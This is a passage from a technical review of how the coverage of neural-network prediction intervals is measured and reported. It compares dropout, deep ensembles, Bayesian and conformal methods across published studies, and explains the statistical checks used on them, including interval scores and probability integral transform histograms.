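Suppose one method misses 50 of 1,000 outcomes and another misses 65, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. If they miss 40 of the same records, then $b=25$ and $c=10$, and the gap is significant at the 5% level because it exceeds the threshold of about 1.2 points. If they never miss the same record, the threshold is 2.1 points and the gap is not significant. The two published coverage figures alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

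Repeating the random split reduces the error in measured coverage less than it seems to. Twenty test sets of 51 records from a dataset of 506 contain 1,020 results, but many records appear several times. Dividing the single-split error of 3.1 points by $\sqrt{20}$ gives 0.7 points, but if the intervals tend to miss the same records in every split, the actual error is about 1.2 points.

### Test records that share their errors

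The formula fails when hits and misses come in runs. Suppose that a test set has five simulations of 200 time steps each, and that hits at any two steps of one simulation have a correlation of 0.5. With $m$ steps per simulation and correlation $\rho$, the effective number of records is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{1000}{1+199\times 0.5} \approx 10$$

The standard error at 95% is then about 7 points instead of 0.7. Consecutive hours of data from a power plant have the same problem. Holding out whole simulations or long blocks of time, and resampling those units to estimate the standard error, addresses it. Splitting a time series at random also puts neighbouring hours in the training and test sets, which makes the test too easy. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) argues that the established calibration checks do not fully account for the order in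 which forecasts arrive.

All predictions from one trained network also share its errors. Sluijterman and colleagues illustrate this with a line through the origin, $y = ax + \varepsilon$. If a confidence interval for $a$ contains the true slope, the intervals for $ax$ contain the true mean of $y$ at every input; otherwise they contain it at none. Even a perfect 95% procedure therefore covers the true function at either 0% or 100% of the inputs in any single test set. Noise weakens this effect for prediction intervals, but measuring the effect still requires retraining on new data.

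### Several levels, and each side separately

A method can pass at 95% and fail elsewhere. Suppose that the predicted standard deviation is exactly right, but the errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces more very small and very large errors than the normal. Intervals based on the normal distribution then have this coverage:

| Nominal coverage | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
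|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual coverage | 67% | 89% | 96% | 98% |

At 99%, the method misses twice as often as it should. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, treats the insensitivity to heavy tails at 95% as an advantage. On many datasets of molecular properties, two standard deviations gave accurate 95% intervals despite heavy tails, and coverage was quicker and more reliable to test than the variance of the errors. This is a good reason to test 95% intervals by their coverage, but 99% intervals need a direct test.

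If every outcome falls inside its prediction interval, coverage can't show how much too wide the intervals are. In that case, Pernot compares the intervals' average width with the width of the central 95% range of the observed errors. A ratio of 2 means that the intervals are about twice as wide as necessary.

A central 95% interval should miss 2.5% of outcomes on each side. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) includes this requirement in its definition of calibration. Of 50 misses, 32 above and 18 below could be chance, but 40 above and 10 below almost certainly means that the predictions are too low. Comparing the misses on each side would reveal the humid-day error, where the noise estimate included the networks' bias and coverage still reached 97%.

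### The probability integral transform

Checking every level and both sides at once takes one number per record. Let $F_i$ be the predicted cumulative distribution for record $i$, and compute

$$u_i = F_i(y_i)$$

If a network predicts a normal distribution with mean 455 MW and standard deviation 4 MW, and the output is 459 MW, then $u = F(459) = \Phi(1) = 0.84$, where $F$ is the predicted cumulative distribution function. If the predicted distribution is correct and continuous, $P(F(Y)\le u) = P(Y \le F^{-1}(u)) = u$, so the values of $F(Y)$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of values between 0.025 and 0.975 is the coverage of the central 95% interval, and the share below 0.025 is the share of outputs that fall below the interval.

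The usual display is a histogram of these values. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a U shape means the distributions are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a lopsided histogram means bias. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) compares predicted standard deviations of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 when the correct value is 1. With ten bins and normal outcomes, the two end bins should together hold 20% of the values. They hold 34% when the predicted standard deviation is 0.75 and 11% when it is 1.25.

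The number of bins depends on the size of the test set. With 1,000 independent records and 20 bins, each bin should hold 50 values, give or take about 14. With 100 records, the bars would be mostly noise. *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (2026) uses 1,000 bins, which would need about 100,000 independent outcomes to put 100 in each. For a time series, *Neural Lévy SDE for State–Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting* (2025) also checks whether the transformed values are correlated with earlier ones, up to 20 steps back. Correlation means the forecasts stay too high or too low for stretches at a time.

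A flat histogram shows calibration only on average over inputs, because a forecaster who ignores the inputs and always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes also produces one.

### Coverage by group and by predicted width

The remaining checks measure coverage within groups of test records. One groups the records by an input, such as temperature. Another groups them by interval width. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) summarizes each check by the lowest coverage in any group. If the narrowest intervals undercover and the widest overcover, the widths vary more than the errors do. Grouping by width can't work for a method that gives every input the same width.

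The lowest of several coverage estimates is biased downwards. With 1,000 records in ten groups, a method with exactly 95% coverage everywhere will show about 91% in its worst group. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns of the same bias in a check that searches many slices of the input space for the worst coverage.

Groups used to check coverage should be defined by things known before the outcome. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) grouped simulated data by the outcome itself and found that intervals with correct overall coverage undercovered the lowest and highest outcomes and overcovered those in the middle. Even ideal intervals would show some of this pattern, since large noise is often what makes an outcome extreme.

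On real data nobody knows the true function, so Sluijterman and colleagues recommend simulation. To imitate a dataset of Boston house prices, they fitted one random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the prices and another to the first forest's squared errors. They treated these as the true mean and noise variance, generated new outcomes, retrained the networks many times and measured coverage at each input. Dropout and an ensemble trained on resampled records both came close to 80% coverage on average, but their intervals were too wide or too narrow for almost every house.

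The method with better average coverage can have worse coverage at individual inputs. In another of their simulations, the noise varied with the input, but both methods assumed it was constant. Nominal 90% intervals had an average coverage of 86% for the ensemble and 83% for dropout. Coverage at individual inputs typically differed from 90% by about 10 percentage points for the ensemble and about 7 for dropout.

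### The interval score

A coverage count treats a miss by 0.1 MW and a miss by 20 MW alike. The interval score adds a penalty for the size of a miss to the width of the interval. For a central interval from $L$ to $U$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, it is

$$S = (U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(L-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<L\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-U)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>U\}$$

Lower scores are better here, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out that some of the literature reverses the sign. At the 95% level, $\alpha = 0.05$ and the penalty is 40 per unit outside the interval. The interval from 447 to 463 MW scores 16 if the output is 455 MW, 20 if it is 463.1 MW and 96 if it is 465 MW.

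The factor $2/\alpha$ gives the correct interval the best expected score. For a 95% interval, raising the upper bound by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the score of every record and subtracts $40\delta$ from the score of every record whose outcome lies above the bound. Raising the bound therefore lowers the average score only while more than 2.5% of outcomes lie above it. By the same argument, the best lower bound has 2.5% of outcomes below it.

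Consider again the plant whose noise has a standard deviation of 3.0 MW in cool hours and 4.6 MW in hot ones, with equal numbers of each. One method always gives ± 7.8 MW. The other gives ± 5.9 MW in cool hours and ± 9.0 MW in hot ones. Both predict the average output correctly. The table shows their expected results:

| | Constant width | Varying width |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in cool hours | 99% | 95% |
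| Coverage in hot hours | 91% | 95% |
| Overall coverage | 95% | 95% |
| Average width (MW) | 15.6 | 14.9 |
| Average interval score (MW) | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Average negative log-likelihood | 2.78 | 2.73 |

About two-thirds of the difference in score comes from cool hours. The constant intervals are too wide in those hours and score 16.0, against 14.0 for the varying ones. In hot hours the constant intervals are too narrow, and the penalties for misses bring their score to 22.4, against 21.5 for the varying ones.

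Allen and colleagues found similar separations in 1,000 simulated cases with nominal 90% intervals. The ideal forecaster covered 88% and scored 4.23. A forecaster who mixed the ideal forecast with a randomly shifted copy covered 89% and scored 4.56, and one who ignored the inputs covered 91% and scored 5.92. Ranking them by how close their coverage was to 90% would not have put the ideal forecaster first. Allen and colleagues also tested eight methods on Tennessee school data with 433 test records. All had roughly correct coverage, but most scored worse than a single constant range taken from the test outcomes. The comparison favors that range, since no forecaster could know it beforehand, but it shows how little the intervals gained from the inputs.

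When forecasters publish intervals at several levels, a weighted sum combines the interval scores into one number. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) discuss this for COVID-19 forecasts in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* splits the sum into interval width, overprediction and underprediction, which shows why a forecast scored badly.

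### The negative log-likelihood

The negative log-likelihood, the loss that trains a network's variance output, can also score the whole predicted distribution on test records by its density at the outcome. The power-plant figures above include the constant $\frac12\log 2\pi$, which the training loss leaves out. The score divides the squared error by twice the predicted variance, so it penalises large misses far more steeply than the interval score does. With a predicted standard deviation of 4 MW, an error of 20 MW adds 12.5 and an error of 40 MW adds 50. A few records with a tiny predicted variance can therefore dominate the average.

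Both scores also improve when the predictions become more accurate, even if the uncertainty estimates are no better. Sluijterman and colleagues note that dropout matched or beat earlier methods on likelihood across ten datasets but also had lower prediction error on nine of them, so the likelihood alone can't show whether its uncertainty estimates improved. This doesn't matter to someone choosing a forecasting system, who wants accuracy too. But anyone claiming that a method estimates uncertainty better should also report its prediction error and coverage.

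### When rankings change with the training data

Even with a good score, a ranking of methods applies only to the training set used. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (April 2026), Zhan, Hu and colleagues measured how much rankings depend on the training set. They compared six methods: a single network with a variance output, dropout, a deep ensemble, SWAG, Bayes by Backprop and conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on a calibration set. All used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

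The experiments used one synthetic dataset and four real ones, on building energy use, concrete strength, robot-arm motion (Kin8nm) and yacht drag. Each dataset had a fixed test set of 30% of the records. From the rest, 50 random training sets were drawn at each size from 30 to 500 records, as far as the data allowed, and every method was retrained on each set.

Their metrics were the coverage and width of nominal 90% intervals, the negative log-likelihood, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS is the squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, added up over all values:

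$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Lower is better, and for a single-number prediction the CRPS equals the absolute error.

They then fitted a statistical model in which each result is the method's own average plus an effect of the particular training set, shared by all methods, plus noise whose size depends on the method. This gave the probability that dropout has a lower average CRPS than the ensemble:

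| Training records | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

Which method is better changes somewhere between 30 and 50 records on the synthetic data and between 100 and 200 on the energy data. Dropout is better on the robot-arm data, and the ensemble is better on the yacht data.

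Even when the probability is 1.00, another experiment could give a different result. On the synthetic data with 50 training records, the average CRPS was 0.192 for dropout and 0.206 for the ensemble, and each varied by about 0.016 from one training set to the next. A new experiment with one training set would put dropout ahead only 72% of the time. Reaching 80% took at least 200 records. The paper's appendix gives the multiplier for this calculation as 1.28, but the results match the correct value, 0.84.

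Coverage was even less stable. With 50 training records, its standard deviation across training sets was 4.7 points for dropout and 16.9 for SWAG. These figures exclude sampling error in the test records because the test set stayed the same. The ranking also depends on the metric. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Its median between the CRPS and interval-score rankings was about 0.58 with 30 records and 0.75 with 500.

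The methods also responded differently to more data, as the synthetic results show:

| Method | Coverage, 50 records | Coverage, 500 records | CRPS, 50 records | CRPS, 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0% | 4% | 0.277 | 0.216 |
| Dropout | 69% | 84% | 0.192 | 0.149 |
| Deep ensemble | 58% | 56% | 0.206 | 0.170 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 57% | 77% | 0.202 | 0.162 |
| SWAG | 89% | 56% | 1.287 | 0.175 |
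| Conformal prediction | 93% | 87% | 0.240 | 0.185 |

The single network's predicted variance collapsed towards zero, the overfitting that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had warned about. An ensemble of such networks gets its variance almost entirely from disagreement among its members, which probably explains why its coverage did not improve with more data. Dropout's regularisation may have limited the collapse. The comparison therefore partly tests how each method is affected by 500 passes through a small training set, and ensembles that stop training earlier might rank differently.

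On the concrete data, conformal coverage fell from 93% with 30 training records to 59% with 500. Conformal prediction guarantees its coverage on average if the calibration and test records are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The drop to 59% suggests that the test records differed systematically from the rest, perhaps because the split followed the order of the file. If so, the concrete rankings reflect how well the methods handle unfamiliar mixtures more than how well they handle small training sets.

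Zhan and colleagues left out SWAG runs that failed to converge, which were 42% of the runs on the synthetic data with 30 records, so SWAG's figures overstate its performance. The results probably also understate the variation between training sets of 500, because any two such sets drawn from the 840 synthetic records share about 60% of their records.

### Reading a published coverage claim

- Find the interval formula, and check that it includes the noise variance.
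- Find the number of independent test records (whole simulations or blocks of time, where these apply) and work out the standard error.
- Check that nobody used the test records to tune the dropout rate, noise variance or prior.
- Look for the width in standard deviations of the outcome, and for an interval score or likelihood alongside the prediction error.
- Look for coverage at a second level, misses on each side, and coverage by group with the group sizes.
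- Check how many training sets and seeds the result covers, and what happened to failed runs.
- Ask whether the test records resemble the cases where someone will use the intervals.

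## Coverage measured for the three methods

Published coverage figures for nominal 95% intervals from these methods range from below 10% to 100%. Much of this variation depends on whether the researchers added noise variance to their intervals. Poor noise estimates and errors common to all the networks explain much of the rest.

### Nine regression datasets

Kompa and colleagues published an early large comparison in 2021, using nine public datasets that ranged from 308 sailing yachts to 45,730 proteins, with 20 random splits of each. For each method, they tried 100 random settings of the network and its training, and kept the one with the lowest prediction error on validation data, regardless of coverage.

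The ensemble intervals came from the quantiles of 40 networks' predictions, and the dropout intervals came from the quantiles of 200 passes. The comparison also included last-layer dropout, which switches off units only in the final layer, and two Bayesian networks fitted by variational inference, one with distributions on all its weights and one with distributions on the last layer only. Each cell below gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, then their average width in standard deviations of the outcome. The last row averages the nine datasets with equal weight.

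| Dataset | Ensemble | Dropout | Last-layer dropout | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 59% (0.44) | 60% (0.69) | 19% (0.19) | 94% (1.30) |
| Concrete strength | 59% (0.48) | 73% (1.03) | 9% (0.10) | 96% (1.51) |
| Building energy | 87% (0.24) | 80% (0.59) | 26% (0.14) | 98% (0.84) |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 67% (0.55) | 80% (1.24) | 20% (0.20) | 96% (1.67) |
| Naval propulsion | 80% (0.60) | 92% (1.16) | 27% (0.23) | 98% (1.31) |
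| Power plant | 40% (0.25) | 43% (0.34) | 11% (0.09) | 96% (1.00) |
| Protein structure | 41% (0.68) | 38% (0.91) | 12% (0.35) | 96% (2.95) |
| Red wine quality | 39% (0.78) | 36% (0.78) | 16% (0.35) | 91% (2.75) |
| Yacht drag | 92% (0.45) | 39% (0.54) | 21% (0.11) | 98% (0.66) |
| Average | 63% (0.50) | 60% (0.81) | 18% (0.19) | 96% (1.55) |

The standard errors over the 20 splits are all below three percentage points, so chance does not explain these gaps. Last-layer variational inference also averaged 96% coverage, with an average width of 1.29, the narrowest among the methods that reached 95%.

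Kompa and colleagues concluded that ensembles and dropout covered poorly because their intervals were too narrow. That is correct for the intervals they built, but it is weaker evidence about deep ensembles as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined them, because Kompa and colleagues' networks did not predict a noise variance, as that definition requires.

The ensemble's coverage was worst on the wine, power plant and protein datasets. The power plant and protein datasets are among the largest of the nine. With thousands of records, the networks agree closely on the average outcome, but the noise in the outcomes stays the same. An interval based only on the spread of the networks' predictions can therefore cover fewer outcomes as the training data grow.

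### The power-plant gap, step by step

The widths alone account for the ensemble's 40% on the power-plant data. The variational interval is 1.004 standard deviations wide and covers 96.3% of outcomes. Suppose that prediction errors are normal with the same spread everywhere. A range that holds 96.3% of a normal distribution extends 2.08 standard deviations either side of the centre, which gives the size of the errors. The ensemble's interval is 0.249 wide, and if its errors are the same size, its coverage follows:

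$$\text{error SD} = \frac{1.004/2}{2.08} = 0.241 \qquad\quad \frac{0.249/2}{0.241} = 0.517 \qquad\quad 2\Phi(0.517)-1 \approx 0.395$$

The calculation predicts 39.5%, and Kompa and colleagues measured 40.1%. The inferred error of 0.241 standard deviations is also realistic. The plant's output has a standard deviation of about 17 MW, so the error corresponds to 4.1 MW, the same as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found for their ensembles on the same data.

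The ensemble therefore did not necessarily predict worse than the variational networks, but its intervals were a quarter as wide. A width of 0.249 corresponds to a spread of about 0.064 standard deviations, whose square is 7% of the squared error. The intervals did not account for the other 93%, most of which is noise.

The same calculation for all nine datasets, again borrowing the size of the errors from the variational networks, gives:

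| Dataset | Ensemble, calculated | Ensemble, measured | Dropout, calculated | Dropout, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 48% | 59% | 69% | 60% |
| Concrete strength | 48% | 59% | 84% | 73% |
| Building energy | 48% | 87% | 89% | 80% |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 50% | 67% | 87% | 80% |
| Naval propulsion | 72% | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Power plant | 40% | 40% | 52% | 43% |
| Protein structure | 37% | 41% | 48% | 38% |
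| Red wine quality | 36% | 39% | 37% | 36% |
| Yacht drag | 89% | 92% | 95% | 39% |

The ensemble's intervals always had at least the coverage their width implies, probably because the average of 40 networks predicts more accurately than a variational network, especially on the building-energy data.

Dropout intervals always covered fewer outcomes than their width implies. The predictions may have been less accurate, or the intervals may have been wide on the wrong records. If width varies between records for reasons unrelated to the size of the errors, coverage is lower than for a constant interval with the same average width, because widening a wide interval gains fewer outcomes than narrowing a narrow one by the same amount loses.

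On the yacht data, the dropout intervals were wider on average than the ensemble's but covered only 39% of outcomes, compared with 92% for the ensemble. Neither method included noise in its intervals, so that omission can't explain the difference. Verdoja and Kyrki showed that the dropout spread tends to grow with the size of the output, so a few very wide intervals for yachts with high drag could have raised the average while most of the others missed. This is a guess, because Kompa and colleagues give only average widths.

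### Do the variational intervals include noise?

Kompa and colleagues report that they calculated the interval for the variational networks from approximate variances "available for the posterior". They do not state in their description of the method whether those variances include the noise. A predictive distribution for a new outcome includes both the model variance and the noise, while a posterior over the weights gives only the model variance.

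The widths suggest that the variational intervals include noise. On the power-plant data, the variational interval is four times as wide as the ensemble's. Without noise, its model variance would have to be about 16 times the ensemble's and match the prediction error almost exactly. On the protein and wine data, the variational widths are close to those of linear regression (3.32 and 3.16), whose formula includes the noise.

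Both last-layer methods put uncertainty on the final layer alone, but the dropout version had 18% coverage with an average interval width of 0.19, and the variational version had 96% coverage with an average width of 1.29.

If this reading is right, the gap between 63% and 96% comes mostly from comparing a spread-only interval with a total-variance interval, so it is weak evidence about which method estimates model variance better. When Yao and colleagues gave every method the true noise variance, Bayes by Backprop covered 46% and the ensemble covered 84%.

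### Altered images

The same study is often cited for its findings on dataset shift, where the test inputs differ systematically from the training inputs, but those findings concern classification. Kompa and colleagues took class probabilities from Ovadia and colleagues (2019), whose networks recognised handwritten digits and objects in photographs. They turned each prediction into a set of classes by adding classes from most to least probable until their total probability reached 95%. Coverage is the share of images whose true class is in the set, and width is the number of classes in the set.

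| Images | Ensemble | Dropout | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unaltered | 99.8% (1.0) | 99.9% (1.1) | 99.97% (1.5) |
| Digits, rotated by 15 to 180 degrees | 52% (2.1) | 55% (2.3) | 71% (4.9) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, unaltered | 99% (1.5) | 99% (1.6) | 98% (1.6) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, corrupted | 91% (2.4) | 89% (2.3) | 88% (2.2) |
| ImageNet photographs, unaltered | 97% (13) | 96% (13) | 93% (11), last layer only |
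| ImageNet photographs, corrupted | 92% (105) | 86% (88) | 78% (66), last layer only |

The results for corrupted photographs average 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five strengths. The prediction sets grew as the images got worse, from 13 to 105 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for the ensemble, but not by enough to keep 95% coverage. Kompa and colleagues concluded that the methods are likely insufficient for high-stakes uses where such shifts occur.

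The ensemble had the best coverage on photographs but the worst in the regression results. Its regression intervals left out the noise variance. Averaging class probabilities over networks doesn't leave out anything comparable, because those probabilities already include uncertainty about the outcome as well as about the network.

The digit figures overstate the failure somewhat, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9 but is still labelled 6. Kompa and colleagues noticed that coverage rose again beyond about 120 degrees of rotation, probably because digits such as 0 and 8 look the same upside down. They did not test prediction intervals for regression under shift, so these percentages do not carry over to that case.

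### Public datasets with noise variance added

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes*, measured total-variance intervals on seven public datasets, six of which Kompa and colleagues had also used. Their models are deep Gaussian processes, which feed the output of one Gaussian process into the next. These are not neural networks with weights, so the results are more a test of how the interval is constructed than of dropout or ensembles.

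They trained each model with three random seeds and made 64 random draws of the prediction for every test record. To estimate the noise, they took the variance of the training errors and subtracted the average model variance, with a minimum of 0.0001. They then added the noise estimate to the model variance at each test record. The coverage below is for the mean-field approximation, the more standard of the two they used. Coverage with their own approximation differs by less than three points everywhere.

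| Dataset | 50% nominal | 80% nominal | 95% nominal | 99% nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 67% | 84% | 89% | 91% |
| Boston | 56% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Energy | 28% | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| QSAR | 53% | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Concrete | 44% | 78% | 97% | 99% |
| Power plant | 38% | 79% | 98% | 100% |
| Protein | 28% | 85% | 98% | 100% |

On the six shared datasets, the nominal 95% intervals that Xu and colleagues report for this approximation averaged 96% coverage, compared with 63% for the spread-only ensembles of Kompa and colleagues. On the power-plant data, coverage was 98% and 40%, respectively. Prediction errors on that dataset were about the same size in both studies; Xu and colleagues report an error of 0.245 standard deviations.

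The results are much less reassuring at the 50% level, where coverage for energy and protein is 22 points below nominal. Xu and colleagues write that coverage was within 0.08 of nominal in every case, but that holds only for the gap averaged over the five levels they tested.

The protein row is not consistent with normal errors. If errors were normal, a 50% interval that covers 28% of outcomes would be about half as wide as it should be, and the 95% interval from the same distribution would cover about 70%, but it covered 98%. About 57% of the protein outcomes fell outside the 50% interval but inside the 80% interval, where 30% should fall, which means that few errors were close to zero. Consistently offset predictions could cause this. The predicted distribution was wrong even though its 95% interval had good coverage.

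The yacht data have the opposite problem, with too many outcomes inside the 50% interval and too many outside the 99% interval. The data set has only 308 records, so the training errors may also understate the noise.

### Neural networks with and without the noise term

*Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* has figures for neural networks both ways. Its networks forecast seven time series, including weather and electricity use. In a first version, the researchers trained the final forecasting layers on squared error and built nominal 90% intervals from the spread alone. These covered 33% of outcomes for dropout and 25% for a five-member ensemble. The researchers then retrained the final layers to output a standard deviation as well as a mean, and added the predicted noise variance to the model variance:

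| Method, noise variance included | Coverage at nominal 90% | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83% | 1.48 |
| Five-member ensemble | 85% | 1.52 |
| Dropout | 88% | 1.65 |
| Low-rank Bayesian network | 90% | 1.77 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 92% | 2.10 |

The two versions differ in their training loss as well as in the interval formula, so the formula may not account for all of the improvement. The single network's intervals, which use only the noise estimate and include no model variance, covered 83%. Adding four more networks widened the intervals by 3% and raised coverage by two percentage points.

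The ensemble still undercovered by about five percentage points. Its networks learned their noise variance from the training part of each series, so if a series later became harder to predict, that variance would be too small. Bayes by Backprop had higher coverage, but it also had the widest intervals and the least accurate forecasts, with a mean squared error of 0.44, against 0.39 for dropout and 0.40 for the ensemble.

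A noise term in the formula helps only if the network estimates it well. The single network in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* had a variance output, but its predicted variance collapsed and its coverage was near zero on all the datasets. A model with a variance output therefore still needs a check that its predicted variances are about as large as its squared errors on held-out records.

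Dewolf and colleagues also found large differences from one dataset to the next when they compared methods on ten datasets.

### A simulation with no measurement noise

The intervals of an ensemble trained to imitate a simulation can be far too narrow even though there is little or no noise variance to leave out. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (July 2026), Sudeep Chavare compared a ten-member ensemble with the learned-rate dropout network described earlier. The networks took the thicknesses of the bumper beam's two parts as inputs and were trained on 85 simulations, with five others held out.

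Coverage here is the share of 101 time steps at which the simulated position of one point on the beam fell within two standard deviations of the mean prediction. These are the five held-out runs, ordered by the thickness of the first part:

| Run | Thickness (mm) | Ensemble coverage | Ensemble band width (mm) | Dropout coverage | Dropout band width (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.70 | 5% | 2.4 | 100% | 14.5 |
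| 37 | 2.00 | 6% | 3.7 | 100% | 14.3 |
| 83 | 2.62 | 65% | 10.0 | 100% | 15.3 |
| 33 | 2.77 | 67% | 11.1 | 100% | 14.1 |
| 5 | 2.79 | 67% | 11.1 | 100% | 12.6 |

The ensemble averaged 42% coverage, although its average error was lower than dropout's (2.9% against 4.5%). Chavare attributes the low coverage to a bias that all the members share. In runs 16 and 37 the members' predictions were almost identical, and the true curve lay outside their narrow band at nearly every step. Using the Student-t multiplier for ten members, with the corrections described earlier, would widen the band in run 16 only from 2.4 mm to about 3.0 mm.

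The better coverage in the other three runs depended on a training failure. Nine of the ten networks had test errors of about 2.5%, and the tenth, which trained badly, had an error of 6.7%. If nine members agree and one differs from them by $d$, the variance of the ten predictions is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times d^2 = 0.09\,d^2$$

so the standard deviation is $0.3d$ and the band is $1.2d$ wide. A single network about 9 mm away from the others is therefore enough to produce an 11 mm band. Without it, the band in these runs would probably have been as narrow as in the first two.

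The three runs with wide ensemble bands are the only ones whose first part is thicker than 2.6 mm, the upper limit Chavare gives for the simulated designs. The failed network may have deviated most in these runs because the networks were extrapolating. But an earlier test case in the same study also lies outside the stated limits, so the limits may be wrong.

The dropout bands covered everything because they were wide throughout. They were no wider for the three thick beams (14.0 mm on average) than for the other two (14.4 mm), although dropout's errors were larger for the thick beams, at 4.9% to 5.5% compared with 3.4% and 3.8%.

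Dropout with learned rates still requires the user to choose the weight of the term that pushes the rates towards 0.5, although Chavare describes the method as free of hyperparameters. Chavare chose 0.001, and a different weight could have given narrower or wider bands.

Five runs can show that one method did better than another here, but they can't establish 95% coverage. Dropout covered more than the ensemble in every run, which would happen by luck one time in 32 if the methods were equally good. If a run counts as a success only when the whole curve stays inside the band, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. Chavare also trained only one dropout network and checked only one of 13,882 points on the beam.

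The ensemble result is more informative, because a band that misses 95% of a curve has clearly failed, even in a single run. Ensembles that imitated simulations also undercovered in the neural-operator measurements discussed earlier.

### Measured coverage by study

The table lists the main measurements, including those from two studies described in earlier sections. Where a study used several datasets or runs, the table gives the average, with the range in brackets.

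| Study | Method | Noise variance included? | Nominal | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kompa and colleagues, nine datasets | Ensemble of 40 | No | 95% | 63% (39–92%) |
| | Dropout | No | 95% | 60% (36–92%) |
| | Last-layer dropout | No | 95% | 18% (9–27%) |
| | Variational inference | Probably | 95% | 96% (91–98%) |
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, song years | Ensemble of 5 | No | 80% | 20% |
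| | Ensemble of 5 | Yes | 80% | Close to 80% |
| Yao and colleagues, synthetic data with a gap | Ensemble | Yes, true value | 95% | 84% |
| | Dropout | Yes, true value | 95% | 60% |
| | Bayes by Backprop | Yes, true value | 95% | 46% |
| | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Yes, true value | 95% | 86% |
| *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, seven time series | Ensemble of 5 | No | 90% | 25% |
| | Dropout | No | 90% | 33% |
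| | Ensemble of 5 | Yes | 90% | 85% |
| | Dropout | Yes | 90% | 88% |
| | Bayes by Backprop | Yes | 90% | 92% |
| *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, synthetic data, 500 records | Ensemble | Yes, but the estimate collapsed | 90% | 56% |
| | Dropout | Yes | 90% | 84% |
| | Bayes by Backprop | Yes | 90% | 77% |
| Xu and colleagues, seven datasets | Deep Gaussian process, mean-field | Yes | 95% | 96% (89–99%) |
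| *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, five runs | Ensemble of 10 | No, simulated data | 95% | 42% (5–67%) |
| | Dropout with learned rates | No, simulated data | 95% | 100% |

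## Why outputs that are not Gaussian are miscovered

Most of the intervals described so far extend a fixed number of standard deviations either side of the mean, and that number (1.96 at the 95% level) comes from the normal distribution. Real outcomes are often skewed, bounded or prone to extreme values, and this is a common explanation for poor coverage. Non-normal data affect coverage more by distorting the estimates of the mean and variance than by making the assumed shape wrong. If the mean and variance are right, the wrong shape usually changes the coverage of a 95% interval by only a few percentage points.

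### Coverage when only the shape is wrong

Suppose a network predicts the exact mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the outcome at some input, and only the normal shape is wrong. The coverage of $\mu \pm k\sigma$ then follows from the true distribution. The Laplace distribution, for example, has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal, and its coverage is

$$P(|Y-\mu|\le k\sigma) = 1-e^{-\sqrt{2}\,k}$$

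With $k=1.96$ this gives 93.7%. The table repeats the calculation for other shapes and levels.

| True distribution | Nominal 50% | Nominal 95% | Nominal 99% | Misses at 95%, below and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 2.5% and 2.5% |
| Uniform | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | None |
| Laplace | 61.5% | 93.7% | 97.4% | 3.1% and 3.1% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 67.3% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 2.1% and 2.1% |
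| Exponential | 53.5% | 94.8% | 97.2% | 0% and 5.2% |
| Log-normal (logarithm has variance 1) | 82.3% | 96.2% | 97.6% | 0% and 3.8% |

For 95% intervals, coverage is within 1.3 points of the nominal level for every distribution with unbounded tails. For 50% intervals, coverage ranges from 39% to 82%. For 99% intervals, Laplace, Student-t, exponential and log-normal outcomes all fall outside at least twice as often as they should. Accurate coverage at 95% is therefore weak evidence that the normal shape is right.

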